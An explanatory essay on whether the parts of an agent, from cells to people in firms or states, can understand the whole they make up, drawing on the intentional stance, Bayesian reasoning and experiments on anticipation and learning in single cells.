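# Whether the parts of an agent can understand the agent they make up, and what executive function has to do with it

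## What the question is and how the argument runs

A human body consists of trillions of cells, and no cell understands the person it belongs to. A liver cell stores sugar, repairs its membrane and divides when it receives the right signals. If the person is taking an exam, nothing in the cell corresponds to the exam. People also belong to larger groups, such as families, firms, churches and states. Some writers infer that a person, like a cell, may be a working part of one of these groups, or of some still larger agent, whose aims the person cannot understand.

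The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the first half of the comparison its best-known wording in *Sweet Dreams*, a book on consciousness, where he wrote that no single cell in your body "knows who you are, or cares" (reprinted in Brain Pickings' *Philosopher Daniel Dennett on Memes, Luck, Consciousness, and the Meaning of Life*, 2012). The other half, the idea that society is a single organism, is much older. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen traces it back at least to the ancient Greeks and gives it a modern form in which individuals are the cells and their communication channels are the nervous system. DeWitt's *The other superintelligence* treats human groups as intelligent agents outright, because no reasonable definition of "intelligent agent" seems to exclude them.

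One reply to the inference is that cells are a poor guide to what people could understand, because people form long-range goals and make Bayesian predictions and cells do neither. Long-range goals are new targets, far off in time or space, that neither evolution nor a designer fixed in advance. Bayesian predictions are estimates of hidden or future things that combine prior expectation with evidence. The counterargument is that people are less exceptional than this suggests. Psychologists use the term executive function for the control processes with which a person holds a goal in mind, suppresses competing responses and switches between tasks. If the mechanisms of agency also work without executive function, whatever prevents cells from understanding the agent they make up may also apply to people. A related claim is that a whole can use the mechanisms of its parts, but the parts cannot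 use those of the whole.

### When a collection counts as an agent

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing works as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to the thing and expect it to act sensibly on them.

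Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group called Alignment of Complex Systems, uses the third stance as a test of agency. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit counts systems as agents if they have a short and efficient description in intentional terms. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is enormously shorter than a physical account of the same cat. The test doesn't require a brain. In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a neutrophil, a human immune cell, crawling among red blood cells in pursuit of a single bacterium. "It is chasing the bacterium" is again the short description, so a part of an agent can be an agent too. The film appears at the start of the John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023), which also concedes that biology has no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises. The intentional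 stance serves as a working rule until there is such a theory.

The same test applies to collections. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, a 2024 post in the form of a conversation with the AI model Claude, contrasts a random crowd with a corporation. Claude proposed the contrast, and Kulveit accepted it. The best way to predict a random crowd is to look at individual people and the physics of crowds. To predict a corporation, it often helps to ask what it wants and what it believes about its market. A *whole*, or higher-level agent, is a system of parts that passes this test as a system. It need not be cleverer than its parts. A village choir, for example, has a few aims of its own but hardly any means of pursuing them. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory account of what separates a real higher-level agent from "just a bunch of agents hanging out together".

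A reader of the post answered with a toy model showing that agents do not automatically add up to an agent. Two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. A choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it strictly better than every alternative. Suppose both players flip. Each player's choice shows intent, because someone who expects the opponent to foresee and exploit any fixed choice does best by flipping. But the pair's joint choice does not show intent. Together the players control everything except the coins, so two flips give them an average over four outcomes. That average can't be strictly better than the best of the four, which the pair could have chosen for certain. If both play heads instead, their joint choice does show intent, since the pair could prefer two heads to any other outcome.

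The intentional-stance test has an awkward consequence when people apply it to the wholes they belong to, because they can identify as agents only those wholes they comprehend to some degree. An employee who finds that the firm's behaviour makes sense as a pursuit of market share has confirmed that the firm is an agent, and has also shown that a part can represent the firm's goals well enough to predict what it does. An agent that its human parts could not comprehend at all would not look like an agent to them. Only an observer outside it, as one person is outside another person's cells, could find the intentional stance worth taking.

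Biology offers a criterion for agency that depends less on the observer. In Richard Watson's *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), the mark of agency is delayed gratification, which means that the system gives up a short-term gain, or bears short-term stress, for a larger gain later. The competence belongs to the system, rather than to its parts or its builder, when it depends on knowledge that the system gained through experience and that lies in the changed relationships among the parts. An observer could look for this without first guessing the system's goal. The criterion does not yet show whether the parts could come to know that goal.

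### Why one theory for all levels

Kulveit's larger project is a mathematics of agents made up of other agents. Game theory describes interactions between agents on the same level, such as two people, two firms or two countries. Kulveit finds no theory of similar quality for vertical interactions, such as those between a country and its citizens or a mind and its conflicting desires, and sets three requirements for one.

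The objects at every level must be of the same type, so that a whole can be described in the same terms when it is part of something larger. Social choice theory, the study of how votes and preferences combine, doesn't meet this requirement because it takes in agents and produces a contract or a decision. The theory must also be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels and different beliefs at different levels. Finally, its objects must represent goals and beliefs. Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, describe how an agent can be carved out of its environment, but Kulveit objects that nothing in the formalism has goals. It could not express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

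Kulveit's hardest example is a cult, whose members seem to lose some of their own agency to the group. Yet they approve of what they do, and their preferences match the group's, so the problem doesn't show up in a description of what each party wants.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, wants a scale-free theory for a similar reason. Existing theories tend to treat relations within an agent as cooperative and relations between agents as strategic. This gives one level special status, even though people have inner conflicts much as companies and countries do. Ngo's proposal treats every agent as a coalition.

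The analogy "cell is to person as person is to state" needs something like a scale-free theory, one that applies in the same form to both pairs. Without it, the analogy is only a resemblance, which supports few conclusions. Even a scale-free theory would leave much open. The same equations can govern a puddle and an ocean, and a theory that described cells and people in one vocabulary could still imply that they differ greatly in their powers of representation.

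### Using, predicting and understanding

A part can use, predict or understand its whole, and these three relations are easy to confuse. A part *uses* a whole when it gets the whole to serve the part's own ends, which takes no model of the whole. A passenger can use an airline without knowing how it sets fares. A part *predicts* a whole when it forecasts the whole's behavior better than chance. A clerk may know that the firm cuts travel budgets every November without knowing why. A part *understands* a whole when it represents the whole's goals and reasons well enough to explain what the whole does, and so can also judge what it would do in changed circumstances. If the firm moved its financial year, a clerk who knew only the pattern would still expect cuts in November.

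Understanding something, predicting it and being able to use it can each occur without the others. Astronomers can predict eclipses but cannot use them. Someone watching a strong chess player may understand that each move serves the aim of winning, and predict the result, but still fail to foresee a single move. A whole is *incomprehensible to its parts* if no part can represent the whole's goals and reasons well enough to predict or explain what the whole does. Because prediction can succeed at one level of detail and fail at another, "well enough" has to be defined for a particular behaviour at a particular level of detail.

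The claim that no part of a person understands the person is true of cells but false of the brain, which is part of the person and represents the person's goals fairly well. If the comparison extends to a state, a ministry or a planning staff might understand the state even if a single citizen doesn't.

### Four reasons for not understanding

Suppose a shipping firm buys a rival, and some part of its head office cannot explain why. A stapler cannot explain the purchase because it understands nothing. An accountant might be unable to explain it for three other reasons. The accountant may lack the *capacity*, because the purchase depends on thousands of interacting contracts that the accountant could follow individually but not all at once. The accountant may lack *information* that would fit on one sheet of paper, because the board kept its plan secret. Or some *principle* may prevent any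 component from holding a complete and accurate account of a system that includes it, a possibility that theorems about self-representation bear on.

These obstacles differ in their remedies. More memory or better tools help when capacity is lacking, and disclosure helps when information is lacking. Neither remedy would help the stapler or overcome a barrier of principle.

The closest published statement of the incomprehensibility thesis does not clearly separate these reasons. *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong about people bound to superintelligent AI, defines "lower-order irreconcilability" as the condition in which a lower level of thought picks up signals of what happens above it but cannot assemble them into a coherent understanding. According to the essay, the lower level would fail even with memory and computing power at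 their theoretical maximum, just as enlarging the sensory systems would not enable them to monitor thought. This seems to describe a barrier of principle, but a footnote makes the question depend on whether the lower being could understand given enough information and attention, and a lack of either is an ordinary shortage.

The essay argues that if anyone understood the economy as a whole, prices would lose their informational role and the economy would stop working as it does. Understanding would then destroy its object, whether the one who understood was part of the economy or an outside observer who traded on the knowledge. The essay also expresses doubt that a country of the smartest chimpanzees could understand how a human being represents them, because they lack written language and philosophy. That obstacle doesn't depend on being a part either, since the chimpanzees are not parts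 of the human.

A liver cell could do nothing with the facts about the exam, even if it received all of them. If cells understand nothing, they fail to understand the agent they make up for the same reason the stapler does. We then can't use the cell case to assess the reasons that could apply to people, which are capacity, information and principle. If cells do model some of their surroundings, their case is closer to the accountant's.

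A person also has a source of information that a typical cell lacks. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study contrasts the cell, whose function stays fixed for life, with a human being, who is child, parent, neighbour, colleague and club member at once and changes many of these roles over a lifetime. Somebody who has worked for two firms, for example, can compare them. This helps with missing information but does not increase the person's capacity.

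### Bayes' rule

The argument from cells depends on what it takes to make a Bayesian prediction. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false.

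In a hypothetical tissue, a bacterium is near an immune cell on 10 occasions out of 100. A chemical trace reaches the cell on 80 per cent of the occasions when a bacterium is near, and on 20 per cent of the others. So 8 traces come with a bacterium present and 18 without one, and the probability of a bacterium given a trace is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. In an infected tissue, where a bacterium is near half the time, the same trace would raise the probability to 80 per cent. A Bayesian predictor responds differently to the same trace in the two tissues because it expects bacteria more often in the infected one, whereas a simple reflex responds the same way in both.

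### The argument, step by step

The numbered premises below reconstruct an informal argument and quote nobody's text. The argument from cells runs:

1. No cell understands the person it belongs to.
2. Cells neither form long-range goals nor make Bayesian predictions.
3. Whatever lacks both abilities cannot understand an agent, whether or not it is part of that agent.
4. So the lack of these abilities is enough to explain why cells do not understand persons.
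5. People have both abilities.
6. So the failure of cells says little about whether people could understand a larger agent.

The conclusion removes a reason to think that people must fail to understand an agent they make up, but gives no reason to think that they would succeed. If someone who cannot read fails to read a letter in an unlit room, the failure does not show whether someone who can read would have enough light. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes a probability only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. If cells understand nothing, they would fail to understand persons whether or not a general barrier stops parts from understanding wholes, so their failure does not change the probability of such a barrier.

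Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, a LessWrong thread, one participant held that neurons try to predict their surroundings from their own output, and that human goals build up from groups of neurons doing this. Another found it plausible that neurons choose nutrients but doubted that they predict anything, and the two then discussed whether choosing nutrients counts as goal-directed. Under the definition of long-range goals, it would not count, because evolution fixed that target. In the online magazine Edge, Dennett still described most of the body's cells as willing slaves, like sterile worker ants, but he had come to think that neurons are different and have something at stake. The premise has to hold for all cells, so "cells" may be too broad a term for it.

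The shared-mechanism reply runs:

1. Certain mechanisms make a system an agent: it senses its condition, compares that with a target, and acts to close the gap, guided by traces of its past.
2. These mechanisms also occur without human executive function, in single cells among other places.
3. So people and cells differ as agents in degree and not in kind.
4. Cells do not understand the wholes they belong to.
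5. So people may not understand theirs either.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, defend something close to the first three steps. They propose that the mark of cognition is how efficiently a living system searches a space of possibilities, and they apply this measure to systems ranging from single cells to complex organisms. But a cell could search very efficiently without representing anything about the person it is part of, so the step from shared agency to shared incomprehension is weak. Systems that share basic mechanisms can differ in what they are able to do. For example, a pocket calculator and a supercomputer both do arithmetic, but only the supercomputer can forecast the weather.

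The reply is stronger as an attack on the premise that cells neither predict nor set goals. If cells do both, something else would have to explain why they don't understand persons, and that explanation might well apply to people too.

The one-way claim takes up the first three steps here, and the last two connect it to understanding:

1. A whole acts through its parts, so it can put to work whatever they can do.
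2. The whole's own mechanisms consist in the interaction of many parts, and no single part contains that interaction.
3. So a whole can use the mechanisms of its parts, but the parts cannot use those of the whole.
4. To understand a whole, a part would have to use the whole's mechanisms.
5. So no part understands its whole.

*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) makes a related claim. It argues that goal-directed behaviour originates in fields, which are larger structures outside the entities they direct, and that a thing's degree of agency depends on how many of these fields it contains and how deeply they nest. This thesis is about causes and leaves open what the directed entities can exploit or know.

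Two steps of the one-way argument look doubtful even before considering biology. A part can use a mechanism it doesn't contain, as the airline passenger does. Understanding a thing doesn't generally require using its mechanisms, since meteorologists explain storms with equations, without using the storms' mechanisms. The whole also has less complete access to its parts than the first step suggests. A person benefits from the way liver cells fold proteins but cannot decide to have them fold a different one.

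### What would count as evidence

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cells make no Bayesian predictions | The response depends on the present signal alone | With the signal held constant, the response shifts with how common its hidden cause has been |
| Cells form no long-range goals | Every target a cell defends traces back to evolution or to outside instruction | A cell adopts a new and distant target and corrects its course towards it |
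| The lack of both abilities explains the failure of cells | Parts that have the abilities also represent their wholes | Parts that have the abilities, and ample information, still do not |
| The mechanisms of agency occur without executive function | Systems without it reach a target by new routes after a disturbance | A fixed reflex predicts their behaviour equally well |
| Parts cannot use the mechanisms of the whole | Parts that try to divert the whole's machinery always fail | One clear case of a part that diverts it to its own ends |
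| Understanding a whole requires the use of its mechanisms | Models of a whole fail unless they reproduce its full workings | A part predicts and explains the whole from a much smaller model |

A reflex that has tired or become more sensitive also responds differently to the same signal, so a changed response is not enough to show Bayesian prediction. An experimenter would have to show that the change follows the actual frequencies, roughly as in the step from 31 to 80 per cent. Even then, the cell might be following an evolved rule that gives the right answers in the usual conditions without estimating anything. Testing the cell with unfamiliar frequencies would help to distinguish such a rule from prediction.

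Incomprehensibility is harder to test. *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* proposes to measure it by a predictive advantage, meaning that the higher level forecasts events at the lower level, such as a person's next thought, more accurately than the lower level can. This measures how well the whole predicts the part. If a firm's software forecasts resignations better than its staff do, the firm has that advantage, but the staff may still know what the firm is trying to achieve. A direct test would give the parts more information, then more time and better tools, and record whether their predictions and explanations of the whole improved.

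## Single cells: whether they predict, learn and set goals

Cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live on sunlight, have an internal clock that lets them build up their photosynthetic machinery before sunrise. This is prediction in a weak sense, because the cell acts on something that has not happened yet, but it requires only a clock that runs at the right speed and no evidence. A cell that treats one event as a sign of another is stronger evidence against the premise that cells make no Bayesian predictions.

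The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a good opportunity to predict a change in its surroundings. When an animal swallows it, the temperature rises at once from below 30°C to 37°C, but oxygen runs out only later, as the bacterium travels down into the gut. A bacterium that responds only when oxygen falls keeps making enzymes it will soon not need, and starts late on the ones it will need. If it responded to the warmth instead, it could switch enzymes before the oxygen ran out.

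### Microbes that prepare for what comes next

To test whether *E. coli* does this, Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, grew the bacterium in vessels where they could change temperature and oxygen separately. They varied the temperature between 25 and 37°C in some runs and dissolved oxygen between zero and 16 to 21 per cent in others, and each time measured gene activity across the whole genome. If the bacterium only reacts to current conditions, warming it while oxygen is plentiful should not make it prepare for a lack of oxygen.

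Warming did turn down many of the genes that a loss of oxygen turns down, including genes for the reactions the cell uses to burn fuel with oxygen. The probability of such a large overlap arising by chance was below 1 in 10⁵⁸. Across the genome, the correlation between the responses to warming and to losing oxygen was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A general stress response would not explain this, because the response to losing oxygen had almost no correlation with the response to ultraviolet light (−0.06) and little with the response to osmotic stress (0.11).

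Heat might still shut down those genes for some chemical reason that has nothing to do with guts. So the team let the bacteria evolve in an environment where warmth no longer predicted a lack of oxygen. The link between the two responses quickly disappeared, whereas it would have remained if the cell's chemistry made it unavoidable. Later papers describe that environment differently. According to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, it consisted of repeated heat shocks in constant high oxygen, while *Reconstruction of the Core and Extended Regulons of Global Transcription Factors* describes temperature and oxygen as varying independently. Under either description, warmth did not predict falling oxygen.

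*Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) compares this kind of anticipation to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs and proposes that microbes adapt to the order in which events usually arrive. For example, domesticated yeast exposed to the stresses of early fermentation becomes resistant to the later ones, but the paper on nutrient depletion notes that the later stresses bring no resistance to the early ones. If stress toughened the yeast in general, the protection should work in both directions, so general toughening doesn't explain this difference.

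Other microbes act on a trend. *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that preys on other microbes, gathers into spore-bearing bodies when food is short. According to *The cognitive cell*, a 2015 review of bacterial behaviour, a step down in nutrients is enough to trigger this, and the process stops if the supply rises again. Biologists long assumed that the trigger was starvation, because they usually starve the bacteria to produce the process in the laboratory.

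It is unclear how common such anticipation is. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a systematic search across 203 pairs of growth conditions in the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis*. A pair counted as anticipation if the first condition switched on genes that the bacterium would need only in the second. Two pairs met this criterion. In the clearer one, bacteria fed on amino acids seemed to anticipate gelatin, but probably because they cannot tell the fragments of gelatin from amino acids. A useful gene switching on early is therefore not enough to show that a bacterium is predicting. The small number of pairs is weaker evidence against anticipation than it looks, because two conditions chosen in a laboratory may not follow one another in a bacterium's natural life.

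### Whether evolution or the cell did the learning

No individual microbe had to discover the pattern in any of these cases. The Weizmann Institute, where several of the 2009 paper's researchers worked, called the genetic networks "hard-wired" in *Bacteria can plan ahead* (2009). *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which looked for anticipation across seven carbon sources, likewise attributes the bacterium's training to millions of years of passing through intestines.

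Tagkopoulos and colleagues used a computer simulation to show how such training can work. Their simulated organisms were networks of genes, RNA and proteins that mutated at random. The organisms used energy to make the protein that harvests food, so they did best if they made it only when food was about to appear. In the most complex environment described, food appeared soon after either of two signals alone, but not after both together. For more than five million units of simulated time, no organism could use this rule. Eventually a gene duplicated, the copy evolved separately, and a network emerged that followed the rule accurately. Of its 31 links, 11 were essential.

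The essential part of the network is a delay mechanism. The first signal triggers production of a control protein, which starts the manufacture of the harvesting protein in an inactive form and also blocks its activation. When the signal ends, the control protein breaks down rapidly, and the harvesting protein becomes active just as the food arrives. The second signal works in a similar way through a different control protein. If both signals come together, they disable both control proteins and nothing happens. A simulated cell with this network "expects" food, but mutation and selection produced the entire mechanism behind that expectation.

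Selection can build expectations of this kind because its arithmetic has the same form as Bayes' rule. Suppose a population contains several genetic types. Type i makes up a share s(i) of the population and multiplies by a factor w(i) in each generation. Its share in the next generation is

s′(i) = s(i) × w(i) / W

where W is the average growth factor of the whole population. The share takes the place of the prior, and the growth factor takes the place of the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis. As an invented example, let 99 per cent of a bacterial population link warmth to low oxygen and 1 per cent lack the link, and let the unlinked type grow 10 per cent faster where the link is useless. The odds in favour of the unlinked type start at 1 to 99 and rise by a tenth every generation, so after 49 generations it is in the majority. The population has in effect changed its mind, although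 no bacterium in it has.

So the experiment in which the link broke is good evidence that a lineage can learn, but no evidence that a single cell can. The lineage behaves like a Bayesian predictor over generations. An individual *E. coli* keeps preparing for a gut, like a reflex, even in a warm, well-aired flask.

### Cells that change within their own lifetime

The trumpet-shaped pond organism *Stentor roeselii* is a single cell that anchors itself to a surface with a sticky base, called a holdfast, and sweeps food into its mouth with hairlike cilia. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how it responds to repeated squirts of an irritating red dye from a pipette. It first bends away. If the dye keeps coming, it reverses its cilia and spits water at the pipette, and if that fails, it contracts into its holdfast. About half a minute later it comes out again. If it then meets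 more dye, it skips the first two steps and contracts at once. After several more rounds it detaches itself and swims away.

Biologists came to regard the result as irreproducible. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025), the only serious attempt to repeat it, in the late 1960s, used a different species. The systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena and two junior colleagues returned to the original species, *S. roeselii*, and confirmed in 2019 that it can change its response.

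Here the individual cell has changed without selection, but it is less clear that it has predicted anything. Going straight to its strongest defence could mean that the *Stentor* first treated the dye as a passing nuisance and gave up that hypothesis once bending and spitting had failed, or only that irritation had made it more irritable. If the cells do predict, those for which the dye has usually persisted should escalate faster.

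Associative learning would be better evidence, because a cell that connects two unrelated events has learned something about the world that evolution could not have supplied. Beatrice Gelber, who left the University of Chicago in the 1960s, claimed to have trained *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, to associate a bare metal wire with food. Gunawardena believes that her contemporaries dismissed her work for ideological reasons. The evidence is still disputed. Chis-Ciure and Levin, who are sympathetic to the idea that cells learn, discuss a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms have clear limitations and that some fail to replicate.

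Human cells matter most for the argument. In 2024 the neuroscientists Nikolay Kukushkin and Thomas Carew of New York University and their colleagues tested human kidney cells for the spacing effect, the tendency of animals to remember things better when they learn them at intervals. They engineered kidney cells and immature nerve cells to glow whenever a stretch of DNA involved in memory formation became active, and gave them bursts of chemicals that imitated the signals neurons receive. One uninterrupted burst made the cells glow for a few hours, while the same amount split into four pulses, ten minutes apart, made them glow for more than a day. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, an account by one of the researchers, adds that the uninterrupted burst had a weaker effect than the pulses on several other cell components involved in forming memories.

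The cognitive scientist Sam Gershman told Quanta Magazine why such a response might make sense. A signal that recurs at intervals suggests a steady world, in which what a cell has recorded will stay useful, while a single large burst may be a fluke. In a world that changes fast, old information stops being useful sooner, so the cell benefits from forgetting it.

This Bayesian rationale doesn't imply that the kidney cell estimates how fast its environment is changing. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) presents minimal genetic circuits that produce the spacing effect, along with habituation (responding less to a repeated stimulus) and sensitization (responding more). Chis-Ciure and Levin cite computer simulations from 2025 in which networks of interacting genes acquired a conditioned response. At first, activating one input had no effect on the output, but after being activated repeatedly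 together with a second input, it triggered the output on its own. If a few interacting genes are enough, then memory needs neither a brain nor executive function, which is the point of the shared-mechanism reply. For the same reason, memory in a cell is weak evidence that the cell has anything as elaborate as a forecast.

### What a Bayesian cell would have to do

A cell that estimates a hidden state has to allow for the state changing while it gathers evidence. In the earlier example of a hypothetical immune cell, a bacterium is near 10 per cent of the time, and a trace arrives in 80 per cent of the intervals when a bacterium is near and 20 per cent of the others. The example can be extended so that, in each interval, a bacterium that is near has an 18 per cent chance of leaving, and if none is near, there is a 2 per cent chance that one arrives.

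The calculation is easiest in log-odds. If p is the probability that a bacterium is near, then the log-odds are

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

so that L is zero when the two states are equally likely, positive when a bacterium is probably there and negative when it probably isn't. Every interval has two steps. The cell first allows for the chance that a bacterium has come or gone, which changes p to

p* = 0.82 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

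and then it takes account of the signal:

L(new) = ln( p* / (1 − p*) ) + ln( probability of the signal if near / probability of the signal if not near )

For a trace the last term is ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39. For an interval without a trace it is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. Five intervals, three with a trace and then two without, go as follows:

| Interval | Trace | Probability before the signal | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after the signal |
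| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 10% | −2.20 | −0.81 | 31% |
| 2 | yes | 27% | −1.01 | +0.37 | 59% |
| 3 | yes | 49% | −0.03 | +1.36 | 80% |
| 4 | no | 66% | +0.65 | −0.74 | 32% |
| 5 | no | 28% | −0.95 | −2.34 | 9% |

A cell would need very little machinery to do this. Suppose the level of some protein represents the log-odds. Each trace raises the level by a fixed amount, each interval without a trace lowers it by the same amount, and in between it drifts back towards a resting value. A neuron could in principle store the log-odds in its membrane voltage instead. The cell does not have to multiply or divide probabilities, because adding log-odds has the same result.

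The drift is the difficult part. In the early rows of the table it moves the log-odds about 15 per cent of the way back to their resting value, and a protein that decays at a steady rate could imitate that. But at high probabilities the exact rule lowers the probability much more than steady decay does. If a run of traces had brought the probability to 99 per cent, the exact rule would cut it to 81 per cent before the next signal, while steady decay would leave it at 97 per cent. A cell that relied on steady decay would be too slow to detect that the bacterium had gone. An experimenter could use this difference to tell a cell that follows Bayes' rule from one that follows a good approximation.

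A cell of the first kind seems to compute Bayes' rule, not just behave as if it did, provided that something inside it tracks the log-odds for any sequence of signals. We say that a slide rule multiplies, even though it does so by adding lengths. It matters more where the cell gets its four probabilities: those of a bacterium arriving and leaving, and those of a trace when a bacterium is present and when it is absent. If evolution fixed them, the cell can infer what is happening now but can't learn how its surroundings work, because that would require revising the probabilities. If it were moved to a tissue with five times as many bacteria, it would go on expecting the old number.

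The experiments on *E. coli* show that a lineage can revise such numbers, and those on *Stentor* and kidney cells show that a single cell can keep a record of what has happened to it. None of these experiments shows a single cell's record tracking frequencies that its ancestors never encountered.

### Searching better than chance

The other half of the premise concerns goals. Chis-Ciure and Levin avoid the question of whether a cell has something in mind, and measure instead how much better than chance it is at getting somewhere. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the moves that physics forbids, a scale of better and worse, and a horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the system takes into account. The efficiency of a search is then

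K = log₁₀ ( cost of a blind search / cost of the system's own search )

A K of zero means the system does no better than a random walk, and each additional unit means it does ten times better. The comparison is fair only if the random walk has the same possible moves as the system and each move uses the same resources.

The first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards the source of a chemical called cyclic AMP. An amoeba following the chemical takes about 100 seconds to travel ten cell lengths, or a tenth of a millimetre. Amoebas wandering at random spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a rough travel time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, or more than four hours. Following the chemical is therefore 150 to 200 times faster, so K lies between 2.18 and 2.30. A different standard formula for the random walk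 halves the wandering time and lowers K to about 1.9 or 2.0.

The second example is a whole animal, the planarian flatworm, which can regrow its head. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most of these worms within three days. After 37 days in the solution, they have grown new heads that tolerate it, and the activity of about 2,700 of their gene transcripts has changed. To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten genes of those 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new one every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 10²⁰ years. Comparing that time with 37 days gives a K of about 21.

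Most of that 21 comes from the assumption that only the complete combination helps the worm. If each correct gene instead brought some relief, and the stem cells could detect that relief and keep the change, they could find one correct gene in every 30-hour cycle and all ten in less than two weeks, because there are far more stem cells than genes. That would be faster than the worm, using only trial and error. The real biology may be nothing like that, but the example shows that K can be large because the blind search is so inefficient, rather than because the actual search is sophisticated. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as the random walk it uses as its baseline.

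K also takes the goal as given. A homing torpedo would score well on it, although its designers chose the target. The horizon, or how far ahead a system looks, bears more directly on long-range goals. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the amoeba's horizon at one step of about a third of a second, the time cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell. They call such estimates educated guesses, but even if this one is a thousand times too low, the amoeba looks only a few minutes ahead. Its cognitive light cone, Levin's term for the scale of the goals it can reliably reach, is small.

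### Whose goals they are

Some biologists object to speaking of a cell's goals. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and his colleague Richard Gawne make this objection in *Biological agency* (2025). They accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but hold that natural selection and ordinary feedback mechanisms explain this without any appeal to agency. For instance, a biologist can study the signals that start and stop each stage of wound healing, and use natural selection to explain why those signals are as strong as they are. Saying that the organism also pursues the goal of healing doesn't help the biologist predict anything more, including when healing will fail.

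DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. If a stem cell fails to develop into a mature cell and dies, its behaviour does not show whether dying was its goal. Defining a goal as whatever a system reliably reaches from many starting points would make death a goal of animals, since they reliably reach it from every starting point. Unless a goal corresponds to something detectable besides the outcome, explaining the outcome by the goal is circular. Investigators can ask people what their goals are, but they cannot ask cells. DiFrisco and Gawne are also unconvinced that cells have a small amount of what people have a lot of, because an ancestor can lack a capacity entirely, as the wingless ancestors of birds lacked flight.

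The science writer Philip Ball replied in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that agency is a phenomenon that needs a theory, and that this argument wrongly treats it as a rival theory. Light absorption and electron transfer already explain photosynthesis, he points out, yet nobody objects to the word. Nor does selection explain how a particular chase turns out. Foxes have adapted to pursue hares, but we can't tell from that when a tired hare will turn, or whether a fox with cubs to look after will bother. As for circularity, Ball observes that cells correct errors when they copy their DNA, and that there can be no errors without a standard that the copying is supposed to meet.

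Ball seems to be right that calling something an adaptation leaves open how it works. But DiFrisco and Gawne can answer that studying mechanisms fills the gap without the word "agency". Much of the disagreement is then about vocabulary. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that agency often seems to be only a fancier name for plasticity, the long-familiar ability of organisms to respond differently in different conditions. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist who thinks that all organisms can act for reasons of their own, agreed that the key question is what the concept gives biologists that they cannot get without it.

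The two sides hardly differ on where cells' goals come from, which is the point that decides the premise. DiFrisco and Gawne say that the goals of cells come from natural selection, and that people are an exception because they can invent goals unrelated to survival, such as those of games. Ball replies that selection gives organisms goals of their own, or in his words, "evolution introduces goals". On either account, evolution fixed the targets in advance, so they are not long-range goals in the sense that the argument from cells requires.

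A more generous test gives the same answer. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) proposes moving an entity to a random place in its normal surroundings. If it can survive and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals. A gene fails because it needs a particular place among the machinery that copies it, and most tissues fail because they need a blood supply. Many cells pass, even inside an animal's body, although a long motor neuron would not. But the paper considers only survival and reproduction as goals, and no cell had to set those goals for itself.

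The best candidates for goals that a cell sets itself are short-term. A hare looking for food acquires a new goal when a fox appears, and a *Stentor* that gives up on a polluted spot similarly has to find another place to settle. These goals are new and depend on what has happened to the individual, but they are also nearby and serve ends that evolution supplied. Nobody in this debate has given an example of a cell that adopts a new, distant goal and corrects its course towards it.

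### What remains of the premise

So the premise holds for long-range goals. It holds for prediction only in the narrow sense that no one has shown an individual cell learning unfamiliar frequencies in the way Bayes' rule prescribes. Cells do more than react to the present. *E. coli* prepares for conditions that have not yet arrived, and human kidney cells respond to the timing of past signals as well as their amount.

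This leaves the argument from cells depending mainly on goals, and it is not obvious that goals can support it. Representing another agent's goals is a different ability from setting distant goals of one's own. Someone who has never made a plan for the following year can still see that a neighbour is saving up for a house. The argument would be stronger if it appealed to what cells make predictions about. *E. coli* in effect predicts what will happen inside an animal after being swallowed, and brewing yeast predicts the later stages of a fermentation run by a brewer. Both do it by linking one chemical or physical condition to the next. Nothing in either cell corresponds to the animal's hunger or the brewer's plans, and adding more links of the same kind would improve the predictions without bringing the cell any closer to representing either.

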